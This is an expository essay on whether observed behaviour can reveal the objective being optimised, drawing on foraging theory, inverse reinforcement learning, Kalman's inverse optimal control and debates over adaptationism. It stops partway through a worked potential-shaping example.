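# Can observed behaviour show what objective is being optimised?

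## What does it mean to infer an objective from behaviour?

Inferring an objective from behaviour means working out, from what an animal, a person or a machine does, which quantity its behaviour maximises or minimises. Ecologists call this quantity a currency, reinforcement learning researchers a reward, economists a utility and control engineers a cost. The inference is difficult because many objectives usually lead to the same behaviour.

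Suppose a bird repeatedly flies from its nest to a bush full of caterpillars, feeds there for six minutes and flies home. An observer who times these trips asks what the bird is maximising. It might be food per minute, the size of each load minus a penalty for each minute exposed to hawks, or the chance of eating enough before dark.

### The parts of an optimality model

To get a prediction from any of these guesses, the observer has to build an optimality model. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, divides such a model into a decision (what the animal controls), a currency (what it maximises) and constraints (what limits the other two). In the standard model of feeding in patches, the decision is how long to stay in each patch, and the currency is the long-term average rate of net energy intake. The constraints include the assumptions that the bird cannot travel and feed at once, that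 food comes in more slowly as the patch runs down, and that the bird already knows how good the patches are.

Suppose, for illustration, that the round trip takes T = 9 minutes and that after t minutes in the bush the bird has collected g(t) = 100t/(t + 4) units of food. Its average intake over the whole cycle is g(t)/(T + t). Setting the derivative to zero gives a best stay of √(4T) = 6 minutes. By then the bird has collected 60 units in a 15-minute cycle, an average of four a minute, and its current intake in the bush has also fallen to four a minute. In the patch model generally, the best time to leave is when the current rate of gain has dropped to the average for the habitat.

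The bird might instead be maximising its load after subtracting four units for each minute in the bush. It should then leave once another minute brings in less than four units, which again happens at six minutes. Both currencies therefore fit the same stopwatch readings exactly. Their predictions differ if the round trip takes 16 minutes, because maximising food per minute then predicts a stay of eight minutes, while the second currency still predicts six. Stephens reports that animals stay longer when travel takes longer in practically every case studied, which counts against the second currency. But he concedes that many currencies besides the average rate would fit this trend, so long as they favour more food in less time.

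The inference depends on the constraints as much as on the currency. If the bush yields 100t/(t + 1), a bird maximising food per minute should leave after three minutes, so an observer who knows the yield will conclude from the six-minute stay that the bird is maximising something else. An observer who is wrong about the yield can reach the same conclusion about a bird that is in fact maximising food per minute.

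### States, actions and rewards

The patch model has one decision in it. Most behaviour is a chain of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, and the usual framework for that is the Markov decision process. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the formal version. Its parts, with the bird as the example, are these:

- A *state* is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next: where the bird is, how long it has been in the bush, how much energy it has in reserve.
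- An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as staying another minute or leaving.
- The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. If the bird stays, it will probably find another caterpillar, and there is a small chance that a hawk catches it.
- A *policy* is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Leave after six minutes, or after four if well fed" is a policy.
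- A *reward function* r(s, a) attaches a number to each state s and action a, for instance the energy swallowed in that minute.
- The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 per minute, food ten minutes away counts for about 35% of food now.
- The *value function* V(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from state s onwards, if it keeps to its policy.

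For the best policy, the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ and the sum runs over all possible next states. The quantity in square brackets is the value of taking action a now and acting well afterwards, usually written Q(s, a).

Biologists arrived at much the same equation with offspring in place of reward. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, define an animal's reproductive value as the number of surviving offspring it can expect from now on, given its state and the time. In their example a vole can stay under cover, where it uses up one unit of its energy reserves x, or come out for a food item worth e units and run a probability z of being some predator's meal. Writing V for reproductive value at the next time step, the vole does best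 to come out if

V(x + e − 1) − V(x − 1) > z V(x + e − 1).

The left side is the food's value in future offspring. The right side is the chance of death times the future offspring a fed vole would lose by dying. Reproductive value gives food and danger a common unit, which they otherwise lack.

### The forward and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to work out behaviour from an objective. For example, given V, e, x and z, we can calculate whether the vole should emerge. The inverse problem is to infer the objective from behaviour. Suppose an observer knows that the risk of death is 1% and sees the vole come out. If the vole is choosing optimally, the food is worth more than 1% of a fed vole's expected offspring, but the observer cannot tell how much more. A choice between two actions gives an inequality about the objective, and a whole policy gives a set of inequalities.

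Researchers often solve the inverse problem by solving the forward problem many times. *Walking speeds are lower for short distance and turning locomotion* studied people with prosthetic legs. The researchers had not measured the energy these people used to turn or to change speed, so they guessed both values and calculated the walking speeds that would use the least energy. A computer then adjusted the guesses to minimise the average squared difference between the calculated speeds and the speeds people preferred. This procedure assumes that people minimise energy. A close fit therefore supports the two energy estimates, given that assumption, but gives much less support to the assumption itself.

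Researchers can use the same logic to infer constraints. Some have inferred how rich an underwater feeding patch is from how long an animal stays down, assuming that every dive lasts for the optimal time. *A critical evaluation of the index of patch quality* objects that this method does not independently check that assumption. A predator may cut a dive short, or oxygen may run out a little early. Where the curve relating dive length to intake is nearly flat, an animal also loses very little by being some way off the optimum.

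Any inverse method also needs a planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The simplest planner always picks the action with the highest value. Real agents are less consistent, so many methods assume the agent is soft-optimal, meaning it takes better actions more often, with probabilities that depend smoothly on their value. In the standard formula, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the value of that action. If staying is worth one unit more than leaving, the bird stays 73% of the time, and it stays 95% of the time if staying is worth three units more.

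The inverse problem has several origins. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked which control laws for a linear system are optimal under some cost function. Engineers working for NASA assumed that a human operator was optimising something and tried to compute what it was. McFarland and Houston brought the idea into the study of animal behaviour in 1981 as inverse optimality. Econometricians, in work that Kang traces to the 1980s, recovered people's utilities from sequences of choices. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They proposed using it to teach machines skilled behaviour from demonstrations and to find the reward function that a natural system is optimising. They also identified a key difficulty, that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

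### When behaviour identifies an objective

Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same behaviour in every situation observed. Food per minute and the load with its charge are observationally equivalent for someone who has only watched birds whose round trip takes nine minutes, but not for someone who has also watched birds whose round trip takes sixteen.

Two models can give an agent the same objective and predict the same behaviour, but differ in how they explain why its choices vary. Econometricians usually attribute the variation to small random shocks to the payoffs, which the agent can observe but the researcher can't. In one common form of inverse reinforcement learning, the agent instead gets a bonus for randomness in its own choices. Kang proves that, when the shocks and the bonus are suitably scaled, the same reward function gives the same choice probabilities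 in both models, so no record of states and actions, however long, could distinguish them.

An objective is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if they only narrow it down to a set. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the data source as a function that maps each reward function to data. If two reward functions produce the same output, even infinite data from that source cannot distinguish them.

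Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment that could be built on the same states. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which policies are optimal. Amin and Singh therefore count an algorithm as successful if it finds any reward function equivalent to the true one. The only exception is an agent whose reward is the same in every state, because any behaviour is optimal for it. Ambiguity is more serious when the observed behaviour fits two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in another environment, which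 Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability.

Which changes to a reward count as only a change of units depends on the set-up. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) deals with an agent whose unknown reward is added to a known reward for the task at hand. Here only adding a constant counts, because rescaling the unknown reward changes its weight relative to the known one. If a bird's known reward is for food and its unknown reward reflects a dread of hawks, doubling the dread may change what the bird does.

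What counts as inferring the objective also depends on what the observer wants to use it for. Any reward function with the same optimal policies as the bird's own is enough to reproduce the bird's best policy in the same habitat. That function may not predict what the bird would do in a new habitat, and it is even weaker as an explanation of the bird's behaviour.

### Three claims about one bird

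Suppose the evidence does favour food per minute. At least three different claims might follow:

- The bird behaves as if it maximised food per minute.
- Natural selection favoured birds that gathered more food per minute.
- The bird represents food per minute internally and acts so as to raise it.

The as-if claim is only about behaviour. A bird could satisfy it by leaving a bush whenever it has gone some seconds without finding a caterpillar or, where all bushes are alike, by always leaving after six minutes. Stephens warns against confusing the patch model's mathematical condition for the best stay with the way a bird decides to leave. The condition is that the rate of gain at departure equals the habitat's average, and a bird can meet it without measuring either rate.

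The claim about selection is historical and needs its own evidence. McNamara and colleagues list the conditions it requires: the animal's ancestors faced a similar situation, they varied in the behaviour, offspring tended to inherit it, and it affected how many offspring survived. Even under these conditions, selection does not always maximise fitness, and in some genetic systems it lowers a population's average fitness. (For a trained machine, training takes the place of selection.) The as-if claim also does not follow from the claim about selection. Many birds prefer to incubate the largest egg in reach, a rule that probably serves them well in the wild, yet experimenters can get them to sit on objects far too large to be eggs. Selection favoured the rule for its effect on offspring, but here it produces behaviour that no bird maximising offspring would show.

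The claim that an animal represents an objective is a claim about mechanism. A vole avoids hawks because it is frightened of them, and this fear can protect its future offspring even if the vole has no notion of future offspring. Critics of optimality models often object that animals cannot do the calculations in real time. *Irrational choice and the value of information* accepts that argument against claims about the processes that control behaviour, but rejects it against models of what animals do as a result of selection. That seems right, but a biologist who answers the critics in this way cannot then cite the model's good fit as evidence of what the animal is trying to do.

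*An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* (Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) describes how, when a proposed cost function matches the data well, researchers on human movement argue that it is the underlying cause of the movement. The paper notes that, if so, the same function should predict movements in new settings. This is a fair test, and a much harder one than fitting existing data. Passing it would still not prove that people represent the cost function, because a good enough rule of thumb might also pass.

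The biologist Alex Kacelnik has drawn a related distinction between three senses of "rational", which *Vaccine Refusal* summarises. Psychologists and philosophers ask whether an agent reached its decision by sound reasoning. Economists ask only whether its choices are consistent with one another, whatever its goal and however it made them. Biologists ask how its fitness compares with that of others of its species. These senses match the three claims only loosely, because the biologist's sense fixes the objective in advance and the psychologist's concerns the quality of reasoning, which can be poor even in an agent that represents its goal well.

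The economist's sense is closest to inference from behaviour because it uses only choices as evidence. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reduces it to several principles that must hold for there to be a single scale of value across contexts. But an option's value also depends on the chooser's state. A bird that picks the safe bush in the morning and the risky one at dusk looks inconsistent, but it may look consistent once the observer includes hunger in the description of its state. An observer with enough freedom to redescribe states in this way could make almost any sequence of choices look consistent.

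## Is every behaviour optimal for some objective?

Every behaviour is optimal for some objective if the observer may choose any objective. Two constructions prove this for every Markov decision process, and an observer can write down both without knowing the dynamics.

The simpler one gives every action in every state the same reward, c. The agent's discounted total is then c/(1 − γ) whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, a bird gets 10c whether it feeds for six minutes, feeds for an hour or flies in circles all day. All policies earn the same total, so all of them are optimal.

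The other construction gives a reward of 1 for the action the agent took in each state and 0 for every other action. An agent that follows the observed policy gets 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 when γ = 0.9. If it departs from the policy now, it gets 0 at this step and at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the rest. The observed policy is therefore the only optimal policy. This assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. If it doesn't, the observer can add the time, or the agent's whole history, to the description of the state.

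Assuming a soft-optimal agent doesn't help either. In the version where the agent gets a bonus for randomness in its own choices, we can set the reward for each action to the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. On average, the bonus exactly cancels these negative rewards, so every state has a value of zero. The future then doesn't affect the choice, and the soft-optimal formula gives back the observed probabilities. For example, a bird that stays 73% of the time and leaves 27% of the time gets a reward of −0.31 for staying and −1.31 for leaving. This construction works for any nonzero probabilities.

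### Why neither objective explains anything

The constant reward fits every policy, so it would have been consistent with any trip times. The trip times the observer recorded are therefore not evidence for it.

The copied reward picks out a single policy, but the observer has to know that policy before writing the reward. In a habitat with ten states and two possible actions in each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies, each with its own copied reward. An observer who accepts copied rewards would therefore have "found the objective" whichever policy the bird had followed. The reward is written from the bird's ten actions, one for each state, and predicts those same ten actions.

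The copied reward also does not cover cases outside the record. Suppose the observer has only watched birds whose round trip takes nine minutes, and writes a reward for leaving after six minutes in the bush. For a round trip of sixteen minutes, the observer could extend the reward to leaving after six minutes or after eight, and the construction gives no reason to choose one over the other.

An objective of this form can still be the true one. A guard whose contract pays him to leave the gate at six o'clock has such an objective, but the evidence for it is the contract, and seeing him leave at six adds little.

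### Restricting the class of objectives

The claim that an agent is optimising something becomes informative once the observer limits which objectives count. Suppose a bird can stay where it is or switch between two bushes each minute, and its reward can depend only on which bush it is in. If one bush gives more reward, the best policy is to go there and stay. If both give the same reward, every policy is optimal. So if the bird switches every minute, the only reward in this class that it could be optimising is one that is equal in both bushes.

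The observer can undo the restriction by allowing a reward for the act of switching, which makes the copied reward possible again. Less obviously, the observer can add to the state how recently the bird visited each bush, reasoning that a bush the bird has just stripped has less food. This is biologically plausible, but unless the observer checks it by counting caterpillars, the addition is just another way to make switching optimal.

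Restricted classes differ in how much they can absorb. Take the load minus a charge for each minute in the bush, one of the two currencies in the earlier patch example. If the charge is c units, then with the yield assumed there the best stay of t minutes satisfies

400/(t + 4)² = c.

A stay of six minutes gives c = 4. A stay of five minutes would have given c = 4.9, and a stay of eight minutes c = 2.8. Because the observer can choose c to fit any single stay, one stay is no evidence that the bird maximises a quantity of this form. But one stay fixes c, and the bird's stay at a second travel time can then refute the currency. Food per minute has no free parameter once the observer has measured the yield and the travel time, so any first stay other than six minutes would have counted against it.

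### Kalman's theorem

In control engineering, Kalman's 1964 work on the inverse problem gave an exact result for a restricted class of problems. He assumed that the system and the control law were both linear and did not change over time, that the state variables were measurable, and that there was a single control variable. He also restricted the objective to a quadratic cost with constant coefficients.

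The smallest interesting case has one state variable. Let x be the deviation from some target and u the correction that the controller applies, and let

dx/dt = x + u.

Without correction, the deviation x grows exponentially, as it does at first for a stick stood on end. The control law u = −kx pushes back in proportion to the deviation, giving dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so the deviation dies away if k > 1. Let the cost be the integral over time of qx² + u², where q ≥ 0 sets how much deviation matters compared with effort.

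To solve the forward problem, suppose that the lowest cost achievable from x is px². Along the best path, the cost incurred at each moment must exactly balance the fall in the cost still to come, and no other choice of u can do better:

min over u of [ qx² + u² + 2px(x + u) ] = 0.

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −px, so k = p. Substituting this back gives

q = k² − 2k.

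An observer who sees k = 3 can therefore infer q = 3, while k = 1.5 gives q = −0.75. The control law with k = 1.5 is stable, since the deviation shrinks as e^(−0.5t), but the only cost of this form that fits it rewards deviation from the target. The class excludes such costs, so k = 1.5 is not optimal for any cost in the class.

The totals show why. Starting from x = 1, they come to:

| k | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort |
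|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The controller with k = 1.5 uses as much effort as the one with k = 3 and leaves four times the deviation. It corrects more gently, so it has to keep correcting for longer. It uses more effort and leaves more deviation than the controller with k = 2, so no weighting of effort and deviation could make it the best choice. Even if the objective counted only effort, k = 2 would be the best choice that still brings x to zero in the end.

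Kalman's theorem covers systems of any size that meet his assumptions. A stable control law is optimal for some cost of this kind exactly when its return difference is at least 1 in absolute value at every frequency. To see what the return difference is, imagine cutting the feedback loop at the point where u enters the system and injecting a steady oscillation of frequency ω there. The oscillation passes through the system and the controller and comes back to the cut. The return difference is the injected signal minus the returned one, for an injected signal of size 1. In the example it equals 1 + k/(iω − 1), where i is the square root of −1, and its squared size is

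((k − 1)² + ω²)/(1 + ω²) = 1 + (k² − 2k)/(1 + ω²).

The numerator of the last fraction is q, so the size of the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency exactly when q is not negative. As the frequency rises from ω = 0, the size falls from 2 towards 1 for k = 3, while for k = 1.5 it rises from 0.5 towards 1 without reaching it.

Kalman pointed out that this ties optimal control to an older view of feedback as a way to reduce the effects of variation in a system's components. Those effects are smaller when the return difference is larger. If the strength with which u acts on the system changes by 1%, the response to a slow command changes by about 0.5% with k = 3, but by 2% with k = 1.5.

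Keviczky and Bokor, in *Arbitrary Pole-Placement in the LQ Control Paradigm*, analyse a system that is already stable. Without control, its deviation shrinks as e^(−2t), and the feedback u = x slows this to e^(−t). The return difference is below 1 at every frequency, so no cost of Kalman's kind makes this feedback optimal. Intuitively, this is because the controller uses effort to make the deviation last longer. In a second-order system, they find regions of stable designs that no such cost can produce.

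### What a cross term lets back in

All these exclusions depend on a detail of the cost, which is that it contains x² and u² but no product xu. Engineers call such a product a cross term. With one allowed, consider the cost

(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x².

This cost is zero when u = −1.5x and positive otherwise, so k = 1.5 is now optimal. It is the copied reward again, in control theory notation. The same method makes k = 0.5 optimal, because u = −0.5x keeps (u + 0.5x)² at zero even as the deviation grows without limit. Jameson and Kreindler (1973) state in *Inverse Problem of Linear Optimal Control* that, with cross terms, every linear feedback law is optimal for some quadratic cost. Keviczky and Bokor likewise say that including the cross term "makes the problem trivial" for any stabilising feedback.

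However, a cost with a cross term can be written down without looking at the behaviour. Suppose the controller spends effort only on moving the system, not on holding it still. Holding still means u = −x, so the effort is (u + x)². With a modest penalty for deviation, the cost becomes (u + x)² + x²/4. Expanding this gives a cross term, 2ux, and the best control law for this cost is also u = −1.5x.

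For any controller that brings x to zero, the totals of these two costs differ by half the square of the starting deviation. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential shaping. We therefore cannot tell the copied cost from the sensible one by observing behaviour. The reason for preferring (u + x)² + x²/4 would have to come from elsewhere, such as measurements of how much energy the controller uses while it holds the system still.

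### The charge against ecologists

In the 1970s, the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin accused biologists of adding terms in this way. One of his examples was a study by Orians and Pearson, who calculated what size of prey a bird should bring back to its nest if it maximises its food intake. The birds' choices differed from a random sample of prey in the predicted direction but did not match the predicted sizes. Orians and Pearson explained the gap by adding that a bird also has to visit its nest often enough to discourage predators.

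Lewontin objected that the partial success had counted as support for the food hypothesis, while the failure had only led to an extra problem being added for the bird to solve. A theorist who can combine problems freely can present any trait as the best solution to some combination of them, so no observation can refute the claim that the trait is an adaptation. Guarding the nest plays the same role as the charge c in the patch example. If nobody has measured how much an absence raises the danger to the nest, a theorist can set its weight to whatever value removes one discrepancy.

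Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, used this point to attack the whole field. They argue that the biologist may have mistaken the function of behaviour that looks suboptimal, and that behaviour that looks optimal may really serve some other function badly. After observing a behaviour, a biologist can always derive a function for which it is optimal, as well as many for which it isn't.

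They extend the argument from functions to constraints. Any model of foraging has to specify which features of the environment matter to the animal and what the animal can do. In their view, the only way to discover the relevant features is to watch the animal's behaviour. A biologist free to make claims about how the animal perceives its surroundings could then reconcile its behaviour with any function.

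The definition of an activity is just as flexible. If an animal feeds more slowly than it could because it is watching for predators, a biologist can say that predators constrain its feeding, or that its real activity is "foraging while avoiding predators" and it does this as well as possible.

Pierce and Ollason's main example of a repaired model is Cowie's model of foraging in great tits, published in 1977. The birds stayed longer in each patch than the model predicted. Cowie had assumed that the difference in energy use between travelling and searching was negligible. When he included this difference, the new predictions did not differ significantly from the data, and he concluded that the tits foraged optimally. Pierce and Ollason reply that he should next have measured the energy used in each activity experimentally. They compare such repairs to the epicycles that astronomers added to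 circular orbits around the earth, which predicted the planets' movements very accurately although the underlying model was wrong.

They also point out that a biologist who counts the lack of a significant difference as agreement is more likely to find agreement when the data are poor. If an observer has timed only a handful of visits, an average of seven minutes may be compatible with predictions of both six and eight minutes. Timing more visits might rule out both predictions.

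### The replies

John Maynard Smith, one of the biologists who brought optimisation models into evolutionary theory, had already answered Lewontin in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). He argued that a biologist testing an optimality model assumes that nature optimises, and tests only a specified currency and set of constraints together. If the prediction fails, the biologist can legitimately change the currency or the constraints, but the revised model then needs new evidence.

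On this view, Orians and Pearson did nothing wrong by suggesting that their birds were guarding their nests, as long as they treated this as a hypothesis. They could test it. For example, if one parent stays at the nest while the other hunts, the hunter should bring back prey closer to the size that the food hypothesis predicts. If it doesn't, that counts against the nest-guarding explanation.

Pierce and Ollason are aware of this reply and conclude from it that if biologists must assume optimality to test anything else, there can be no evidence for optimal foraging. They are right about the general proposition, and Maynard Smith accepts this.

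Their further claim, that hypotheses about particular functions are also untestable, is much weaker. An experimenter can set the distance between two feeders and weigh the food in each without watching a bird. What the bird perceives is harder to establish, but other experiments can address it. Their advice to Cowie, to measure the costs of travelling and searching, also assumes that someone can find out at least part of what matters to a great tit without inferring it from how long the bird stays. They don't formally contradict themselves, because they order their eight criticisms so that each one applies even if the more fundamental ones fail. But they and Maynard Smith agree on what Cowie should have done next.

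Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987), in *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*, answered Pierce and Ollason in the same issue of the journal. They think most of the criticisms rest on a misreading of the logic of optimisation theory, and they agree only with some near the end of the list, which concern how biologists test foraging models in practice. Pierce and Ollason hold that fitness explains nothing if it just means reproductive output. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel respond that fitness has a definite technical meaning in any particular model. In population genetics, for instance, it is the measure of differences in reproductive success that best predicts changes in gene frequencies. They add that the deepest axioms of every science are circular in some way, and that the justification for a basic definition is practical.

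Nonacs and Dill (1993), in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, apply this idea of a deep axiom to optimality itself. They say it is a tautology at the core of the theory that a perfectly adapted organism leaves the most offspring possible, and that ecologists should not try to test it. Ecologists instead test models that consider a few of an animal's activities at a time, and evidence can favour one of these models over another. Nonacs and Dill's own work on ants, for example, led them to reject both energy intake and worker survival in favour of colony growth.

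This defence works, but it gives up something. If the axiom is a tautology, the success of a particular model cannot support it.

Nonacs and Dill argued against Ward's proposal that animals satisfice, meaning that they do well enough to meet some minimum requirement. They object that the proposal too easily fits whatever an animal does. If an animal turns down food, one can say that it had already eaten enough, and every living animal has done well enough to be alive. The objection is fair, but a similar one applies to their own position. They say that if an animal has to decide in under a second, a quick and largely effective rule of thumb is optimal, so constraints do not disprove optimality and only add new factors. A biologist who could invent a deadline whenever an animal fell short of the optimum would never see a model fail. Nonacs and Dill answer that biologists must state an optimality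 model's assumptions clearly enough for someone to refute them. Here, that means checking whether the deadline exists.

### Testing whether a trait is optimal

Maynard Smith and Nonacs and Dill protect optimality from refutation by assuming it. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, want to test it, at least for one trait at a time. They separate three claims that biologists often run together:

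- Natural selection played some role in the evolution of the trait.
- Natural selection was an important cause of its evolution.
- Natural selection is a sufficient explanation of the trait, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning that it does better than the alternatives considered.

Each claim implies the ones above it but not the ones below. Selection can be present but unimportant when the population is small and the fitness difference is slight. Chance outweighs selection when 2Ns is far below 1, where N is the effective population size and s is the fitness disadvantage of one variant of a gene. If N is 1,000 and s is one in 100,000, then 2Ns is 0.02, and a biologist can ignore selection when predicting the average trait.

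Selection can also strongly affect a population without producing the optimum. For example, biologists generally agree that in parts of Africa the fittest people have one sickle-cell copy of a gene and one normal copy. When two such people have children, on average only half of the children inherit one copy of each kind, so selection cannot give everyone the best combination.

To test the strongest claim, Orzack and Sober propose a "censored model", in which selection is the only evolutionary force. It leaves out mutation, migration, chance and genetic obstacles like the sickle-cell case. If its predictions fit the observations statistically well enough that adding the other forces could not significantly improve them, the biologist may regard the trait as optimal. Biologists commonly check only whether a trait changes in the predicted direction, which Orzack and Sober consider a very weak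 test. This agrees with Stephens's concession that many currencies predict longer stays when travel takes longer. Orians and Pearson's first model got the direction right but failed by the stricter standard.

Even an exact fit to a model with selection may not show that selection was at work. Orzack and Sober cite a case in which a model without selection predicts the same distribution of outcomes, so the same data fit both.

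Orzack and Sober also require comparisons between individuals. Suppose a model predicts that a stable population of birds should make 60% of its visits to bush A and 40% to bush B, and observers find exactly that. Each bird might be dividing its visits 60 to 40, or six birds in ten might always visit A while the rest always visit B. Orzack and Sober count only the first arrangement as optimal behaviour by individuals. In the second, something other than selection explains why one bird differs from its neighbour.

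A dispute over ground squirrels shows how such comparisons can help test a model. In a study by Ritchie, 63% of the animals foraged as an optimal diet model predicted, and Ward took the remaining 37% as evidence against optimality. Nonacs and Dill reply that those squirrels had lower reproductive success, as expected if the model had identified the right diet. They add that the model would have failed if few squirrels had foraged as predicted and reproductive success had not varied with how they foraged. The population was still not at the optimum, and Nonacs and Dill predict that the share of optimal foragers will rise if the habitat stays the same.

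Orzack and Sober argue that adaptationism can be tested, despite the complaint that biologists can always replace a failed optimality model with another. They respond that explanations without optimality are just as easy to invent, so if the complaint made adaptationism untestable, it would also make the rival view, that several forces matter, untestable. They define adaptationism as the generalisation that selection is a sufficient explanation for most traits above the molecular level and that these traits are locally optimal. One failed optimality model does not refute this generalisation, but a long run of failures would. In 1994 they knew of only two sets of studies that had distinguished between selection being important and a trait being optimal, so the testing had hardly begun.

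The proposal leaves the modeller some freedom, because even a censored model needs constraints. Many models of sex ratio, for example, compare only parents with equally large broods. A biologist whose model fails could reclassify an obstacle to the optimum as a constraint, and report that the trait is optimal given that constraint. This revision, too, needs independent evidence.

### What survives of the charge

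The bare claim that an animal is optimising something has no empirical content. Lewontin, like Pierce and Ollason, is right about this, as the constant and copied rewards show, and none of the replies gives the claim any content. A biologist who fits a model to great tits and concludes that they "forage optimally" has shown at most that the birds behave as the model predicts under one particular currency and set of constraints.

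The charge fails against a model whose currency and constraints the biologist fixed before looking at the behaviour, because such a model can be wrong. Kalman's class rules out k = 1.5, and food per minute rules out every stay but one at each travel time. When the model passes, whether anything interesting follows depends on how good the reasons for the restriction were. Engineers often use quadratic costs because the mathematics is manageable, which is no reason to think an animal or a person has one. A control law that fails Kalman's test may therefore be optimal for a sensible cost outside his class.

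Models that someone has adjusted after seeing the data fall between these two cases, and most of the dispute is about them. An adjusted model may well be correct, and Cowie's probably improved on his first, since a bird is unlikely to use exactly as much energy travelling as searching. But an adjusted model's fit to the data that prompted the adjustment is weak evidence, and the more freedom the modeller had to adjust it, the weaker that evidence is. This also affects the tally of successes and failures that Orzack and Sober hope to use to judge adaptationism. Counting Cowie's amended model as a success would be a mistake, because on the evidence that Pierce and Ollason describe, his work supplies one failure and one untested model.

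## Which objectives does one observed policy leave standing?

An observer who is free to adjust the constraints after seeing the behaviour can make almost any objective fit. Suppose instead that only the reward is unknown. The observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the planner, and has unlimited data on one agent in one environment.

With unlimited data, an observer can learn the whole policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the agent keeps returning to every state, these frequencies converge on the policy's probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, treat estimating the policy as a separate and easier task. The observer must then work out mathematically which rewards fit this policy under the given dynamics. Researchers, including Lazzati and Metelli (2025) in *Generalizing Behavior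 via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the set of these rewards the feasible set.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell worked out the feasible set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their agent always takes a best action, and its reward R(s) depends only on the state. In each state, label the observed action 1. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

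(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The terms are:

- R is a column of rewards, one for each state.
- P₁ is a table of transition probabilities. Its row for state s gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes the observed action there. Pₐ is the same table for action a.
- I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹ equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + … . Its entry for states s and s′ is the discounted number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy. Multiplying this matrix by R therefore gives V, the value of every state.
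- P₁ − Pₐ, multiplied by V, gives the expected value of the next state after the observed action minus its expected value after a.

Oh's derivation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from the rule that the best action maximises R(s) plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent gets R(s) whatever it does in s, so R(s) does not affect which action is best. The condition for optimality is therefore that no alternative action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. Checking one departure from the policy at a time is enough, because a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal.

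Take a bird that can be at its nest or in a food patch. Each minute it either stays where it is or flies to the other place, and γ is 0.5. The observer sees it fly from the nest to the patch and stay there. Following this policy, the bird gets R(patch) every minute once it is in the patch, so V(patch) = 2R(patch) and V(nest) = R(nest) + R(patch). The condition V(patch) ≥ V(nest) then reduces to

R(patch) ≥ R(nest).

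The observer learns which place gives more reward, but not how much more. The condition also allows the trivial case in which both places give the same reward.

In larger problems the condition is a long list of such inequalities, all linear in R, so the sum of two feasible rewards is also feasible. An algorithm that has to return one reward needs another rule to choose it. Ng and Russell's rule, as Cao and colleagues describe it, picks the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, the rule assigns 1 to the patch and −1 to the nest, although 0.1 and 0 fit the bird's behaviour just as well.

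### Potential shaping

When the reward can also depend on the action or the next state, there is a further ambiguity, which doesn't rely on the agent's choices being all-or-nothing. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and call it the state's potential. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum of the added terms is

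[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the opening bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next one, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

With a finite number of states, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The agent's total therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whichever path it takes. This shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

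The derivation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The two costs for the gentle controller in the previous section are related by such shaping, with half the squared deviation as the potential.

### Two birds with the same policy

Suppose that the bird gets 1 for each minute it stays in the patch, pays 0.1 for each flight, and gets nothing for staying at the nest. Call this the presence reward. Now give the patch a potential of 2 and the nest a potential of 0. With γ = 0.5, shaping turns the presence reward into what we can call the arrival reward:

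| Move | Presence reward | Added by shaping | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest to patch | −0.1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 | 0.9 |
| Stay in patch | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
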